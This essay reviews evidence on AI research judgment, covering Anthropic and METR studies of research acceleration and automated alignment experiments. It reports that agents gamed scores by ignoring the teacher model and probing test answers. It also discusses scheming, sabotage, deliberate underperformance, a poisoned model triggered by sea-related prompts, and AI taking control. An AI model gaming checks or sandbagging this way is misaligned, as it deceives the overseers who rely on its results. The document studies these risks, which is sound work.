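Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgment with its researchers' using records of real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. The sessions dealt with open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Models received only the work up to that point and suggested the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual move was better.

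Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researchers 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, beat them 64% of the time. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

These scores don't mean that Claude chooses better than researchers do, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, and $f$ is the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, the model would win more than half of all comparisons only if

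$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f) > 0.5$$

which requires $f$ to be above 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. Taste-Bench is slanted the other way, since most of its questions come from detours that AI agents took.

Anthropic ran the second test to check for bias in the judge, and the 20% result rules out a judge that always prefers Claude's answers. Hindsight is still a problem, because the judge knew what happened after the researcher's move but had to imagine what would have happened after the model's. A known failure makes most sensible alternatives look good, and a known success makes them look unnecessary, so the models' true success rate may be less extreme in both sets. Measuring it would require carrying out the models' suggestions too.

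### What faster research implies about judgment

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Progress on a combined benchmark score was 1.9 times as fast, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

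METR reported less about judgment. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". It was also uncertain about the link between benchmark scores and broader ability.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. It redacted intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether people's choices of experiment were slowing the work down.

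Companies can also leave their doubts out of public statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. A confidential version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour must have grown for the rate of progress to double. Progress comes partly from more training compute, so to double it, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing time for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because the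 easiest improvements run out. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

A boost of that size wouldn't require AI to have good judgment. If judgment takes up a share $j$ of researchers' hours, and AI makes the rest of their work $e$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{j + (1-j)/e}$$

| Share of hours spent on judgment | Speed-up if AI makes the rest 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
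|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |

If judgment originally took less than about 8% of the hours, AI could speed up the work 12-fold without helping with judgment at all. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit share of the work, so even the staff's 12-fold figure is compatible with people making all of the important choices.

The polls are weak evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions. In a more formal poll of 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was four times as much output, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

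Faster execution can also reduce the need for judgment. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. This works only while there is computing time for the extra experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing as AI made researchers faster. The argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

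$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If both grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain. METR had attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra compute reduces that share to less than half.

### An experiment on researchers' speed

Randomised experiments don't rely on people's impressions, but METR has found them increasingly difficult to run. Its early 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR then began a larger study with newer tools, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made its benefit look smaller than it was. The time spent on each task was also hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer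 Productivity Experiment Design*).

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

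The pilot is better evidence than a poll that newer models speed up research, but it measures only the difference between two models. The total benefit of AI could be much larger. The pilot also doesn't test problem selection, because METR had fixed the goal and the score. Even within the task, Fable 5 might have helped by suggesting better optimisations or just by writing working code sooner. A follow-up could separate these two effects by giving both groups the same coding model and changing only the model that suggests what to try.

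### More ideas than people can test

AI writes most of the new code at Google. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and that human developers review the AI's code. The 75% figure covers the whole company, not just its AI researchers, and doesn't show how much people guided the AI before reviewing its code.

In the talk *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, Google DeepMind's Benoit Schillings (2026) describes generating code as comparatively easy for AI, but software architecture, understanding large codebases and planning as still difficult, which gives some idea of where people are still useful.

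Faster work can also leave a team with more ideas than it can test. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. In a discussion of METR researcher Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output, one participant said easier coding let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. If so, good judgment about which ideas to test becomes more valuable as AI takes over execution.

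### Why people still choose the direction

People may keep choosing the direction of research because AI chooses badly, but habit, accountability and distrust could produce the same pattern.

Habit alone is unlikely to explain why researchers at Anthropic still make some choices themselves, since the company estimates that the share of work Claude leads grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. But researchers may be slower to give up choices that they enjoy or that give them status. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

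Accountability is clearly part of why people still review code at Anthropic, since many staff think Claude's code is now about as good as people's and human reviews have become a bottleneck. Some distrust of Claude is also reasonable. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

Anthropic doesn't have people check most of what its agents do. One automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people. People have therefore given up control of most individual steps but kept control of goals. A company that distrusted its agents in general would probably keep more control of both. Accountability could explain why people kept control of goals in particular, because a manager can much more easily answer for a goal than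 for a billion small actions.

In many Claude Code sessions, users decide what to build because only they know what they want. They would have to do this even if Claude planned perfectly, so the logs are poor evidence that AI can't plan. In the same logs, Claude does more work per instruction when the user knows the subject well. This suggests that knowledgeable users give better directions, though they may also be more willing to hand over large tasks.

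The strongest evidence that AI still makes worse choices comes from tests such as SnyderBench and TASTE, not the usage figures, and from the 20% result when researchers had already made a strong move. Newsroom America reports that METR's tests also found public models weaker at judgment than at coding. In an alignment study at Anthropic, agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, so the study couldn't show how well the agents choose problems.

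A company could run an experiment to tell these explanations apart. At random points in real projects, it could carry out both the next step the researcher chose and the one the model chose, with the same computing budget for each, then have people grade the results blind. If the model's choices did as well but researchers kept overruling them, the cause would be habit, accountability or distrust. For decisions that produce results within days, the experiment would take little more than spare computing time. For the choice of a research question, results might take years, and until then nobody would know whether people still made that choice because they were better at it.

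## Judgment in alignment research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that judgment is unusually important in alignment research because researchers can't directly test for some of the behavior they worry about. A developer can work on a model's mathematical ability by measuring its score, changing the training and measuring again, but can't find out whether a future model will covertly pursue its own aims by giving it a chance to cause serious harm. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models trained to misbehave, and then decide how far the results apply to the model they are worried about.

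In most sciences, later results expose bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment research, correction may come too late, because researchers might discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after a company has released a dangerous model.

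A flawed method can look successful. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people miss. Some will be errors a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

Even sound papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a team starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Ten papers then each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then

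$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.05$$

or about 50 times as high, although none of the papers contains a mistake of its own.

Expert opinion can't fully replace the missing feedback, because the safety researchers who rated proposals for Baig and colleagues often disagreed about which were better.

These difficulties don't affect all alignment work equally. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work into experiments, conceptual research on what to aim for and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. Two Anthropic studies support this, at least where people have already chosen what to measure.

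### Two experiments with a fixed score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

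$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained model's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score after training on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after learning from the teacher, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of which chatbot replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, more than twice the total hours two people have in a week, so the result is stronger evidence that agents can supply a lot of effort cheaply than that they have better ideas per hour.

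Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the agents' methods worked outside the setting where they were developed. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where its score was about twice the best human-tuned result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement. This was a single attempt with a simple scoring method, but it suggests that the agents had partly exploited quirks of the small models and datasets they were given.

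The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Agents also worked out correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents running Opus 4.8 on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for small open models, and each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. On each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method closed. The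 method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that improved results on two benchmarks but left a third unchanged scored zero.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the one Anthropic released.

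In both studies, people had made many of the important decisions before the agents started.

| Decision | April experiment | August experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | People chose a problem unusually well suited to automation | People chose ten widely studied failures |
| Score | People chose PGR | People chose the benchmarks and how to combine them |
| Models and data | People chose two models and three datasets | People chose a model for each failure and checked every benchmark by hand |
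| Starting point | People supplied existing methods and gave each agent a different, vague direction | People supplied a briefing, and agents surveyed the literature |
| Limits | People disqualified cheating | People banned copying from stronger models and using test data, and set a check on general ability |
| Methods and experiments | Agents decided | Agents decided |

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed human ideas. They collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 tested methods, while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above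 zero. A researcher able to run a single test could have noticed this and tried something else.

Thirty runs that began from a human-supplied direction did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But each direction was a way to improve a score that people had already chosen, so the result is evidence of experimental taste, not of skill at choosing problems. In April, human-supplied directions did help. Without them, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of only about three times the human baseline. Those directions were deliberately vague, so they probably helped more by adding variety than insight.

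The August study also shows how an automatic check can miss a flaw. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their instruction-following test was too small to catch drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. With the winning method, scores on that test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of those drops could be noise, but drops on all ten suggest a real decline, and an agent that only tries to pass the check has no reason to look for it.

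### Proposing the next experiment

A July 2026 study gave models less help. It hid all but the main finding of each of four recent alignment papers and asked seven models which experiments should come next. Another model, Opus 4.8, judged whether each proposal matched a hidden experiment. The table gives averages over four runs in which models could make up to 64 proposals.

| Subject of the paper | Hidden findings | Fable 5 | Best model | All models together |
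|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a description of the intended values | 8 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Whether models notice words put in their mouths | 12 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| How early training data affects alignment | 9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts | 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the last paper, researchers trained models on a mix of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. The models seemed safe in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned the sea. Five of the hidden findings connected this to inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it unless asked. None of the models being evaluated made this connection. When they were given one of these findings, three sometimes found the most obvious next step, but none found the two deeper ones.

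A low score doesn't necessarily mean the proposals were bad. One model suggested giving testers the fish-trained model without its training data, to see whether they could discover what triggered the bad behaviour. That would be a useful safety experiment, but it earned no credit because the researchers hadn't run it. With only four papers, the study is better evidence that some follow-ups are hard to guess than that models plan badly. It also gives no sign that more capable models do better, since Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four.

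The study originally reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had memorised the third paper, so the table omits them from the last two columns for that paper. A researcher building a similar test pointed out that Haiku 4.5 was released before the paper. The original check had asked models whether they recognised the paper, and the two weaker models had apparently falsely said that they did. The study's author accepted that the cutoff dates were wrong and ran a new check, in which no model could name any of the paper's authors. The critic doubted that any model had memorised any of the papers, so the mistake doesn't overturn the results. Larger concerns were the small number of papers and runs, and whether the prompts had elicited the models' full ability.

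### How automated alignment research could fail

In April 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described ways that automating alignment research could fail. His milestone is AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Developers might never reach it because a scheming AI sabotages its work or deliberately underperforms, because the field has too few experts and examples to train on, or because nobody does the tedious engineering. They might also reach it with too little time or computing power left to use it.

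Carlsmith gives most attention to a different problem, which is that people may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. He sorts research by how people can check it. Some work improves a number, as in both Anthropic experiments. Some resembles ordinary science, where experiments can test competing interpretations. Conceptual research can't be checked with numbers or experiments, so people can only think and argue about it, and their record in such fields is poor. He is more optimistic about automating the first two kinds because they are easier to check, but he says it isn't yet clear whether conceptual research will be much harder to automate in practice. Automated researchers could help with conceptual research, for instance by running many experiments on whether AI assistance makes people better at judging difficult arguments.

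One critic replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgment too. For example, two repeatable measurements of how fast nerve cells reabsorb a chemical can disagree because one measures something else, and repeating the experiments won't reveal that. Carlsmith answered that once somebody suggests this explanation, experiments can test it. The critic's response is harder to dismiss: people can check an AI system's claim that an analysis is missing something, but they have no similar way to check its claim that nothing is missing.

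Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and a coauthor of the April experiment, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he points out that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, using scores such as PGR and automated audits. If models lack taste, developers could train them on examples of it, or let them try many ideas, keep the interesting results and repeat those experiments several times. He adds that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of his team's research time. But he concedes that the team made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025.

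The April result supports the strategy of trying many ideas, and Wen and colleagues suggest that researchers may need diversity more than taste. But the April work used a score, PGR, to identify the good results. Without such a score, identifying good results requires the judgment that the strategy was meant to replace.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's coauthors, raised another objection in reply to Leike. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, would tend to make the same ones. Five independent reviewers who each miss a flaw 20% of the time would all miss it in about one in 3,000 cases, but if they always missed the same flaws, all five would miss it 20% of the time. Pfau also argued that small judgment calls, such as which results to plot, are part of all research work, so people can't check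 them separately.

Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expects people to keep reviewing the important results for some time and to correct the errors they find. He thinks most of the small calls don't matter much. The August study somewhat supports the worry about similarity, since 98% of the agents' methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach. It doesn't show that the agents shared mistakes, because they may have chosen that approach for good reasons.

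### What follows if judgment comes last

If AI acquires judgment last, it will likely do a lot of competent work on badly chosen questions. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150, so work with a clear score will become very cheap. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) notes that people would still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and that some problems are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Alignment research could therefore advance quickly on familiar failures and neglect new ones that have no benchmark.

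If AI lags only in problem selection, people can largely make up for it by choosing the questions themselves, as they did in both experiments. One good question can keep many agents busy. If AI also lags in interpreting results, choosing good questions helps much less, because agents could return convincing but wrong answers.

Leaving choices to people would also limit the speed of research. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that AI would need to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to multiply research output a hundredfold or more. If people kept 5% of the work, output could rise at most 20-fold. That limit would rise to 100-fold if AI took over experimental taste and lagged only in choosing questions, which might leave people with 1% of the work.

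Those limits leave out the time people need to check the results. The August agents produced 1,601 methods, and a person who spent an hour on each would need about 40 working weeks. Research that makes AI more capable may need less checking because success is easier to see. Carlsmith thinks it very possible that such research is inherently easier to automate. If so, alignment would fall behind even if AI helped with both.

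The most serious consequence is that AI could be far above human level at everything else by the time its judgment matches ours. Leike's plan assumes that people will be able to understand the work of an automated researcher about as skilled as they are. If judgment comes last, the first AI system with expert judgment will write code and arguments much harder to follow than a human colleague's. Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking control from people to be capable of first-rate alignment research too. That is less likely if judgment comes late, though he accepts that there may be a range of ability in which AI could take control but not do such research.

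AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, but it still seems worse than good researchers at choosing questions, which partly fits the prediction that judgment will come last. On small, scored problems, though, its experimental taste is already close to expert level, so developers can have agents run well-chosen safety experiments now, before AI's judgment is complete and while people can still follow the work.

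A partial lag is much less reassuring if AI lags at combining evidence and deciding whether a model is safe to release. Neither Anthropic experiment tested that skill. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with a simpler version, in which agents forecast sets of interdependent events and researchers check whether the agents accounted for the dependencies.
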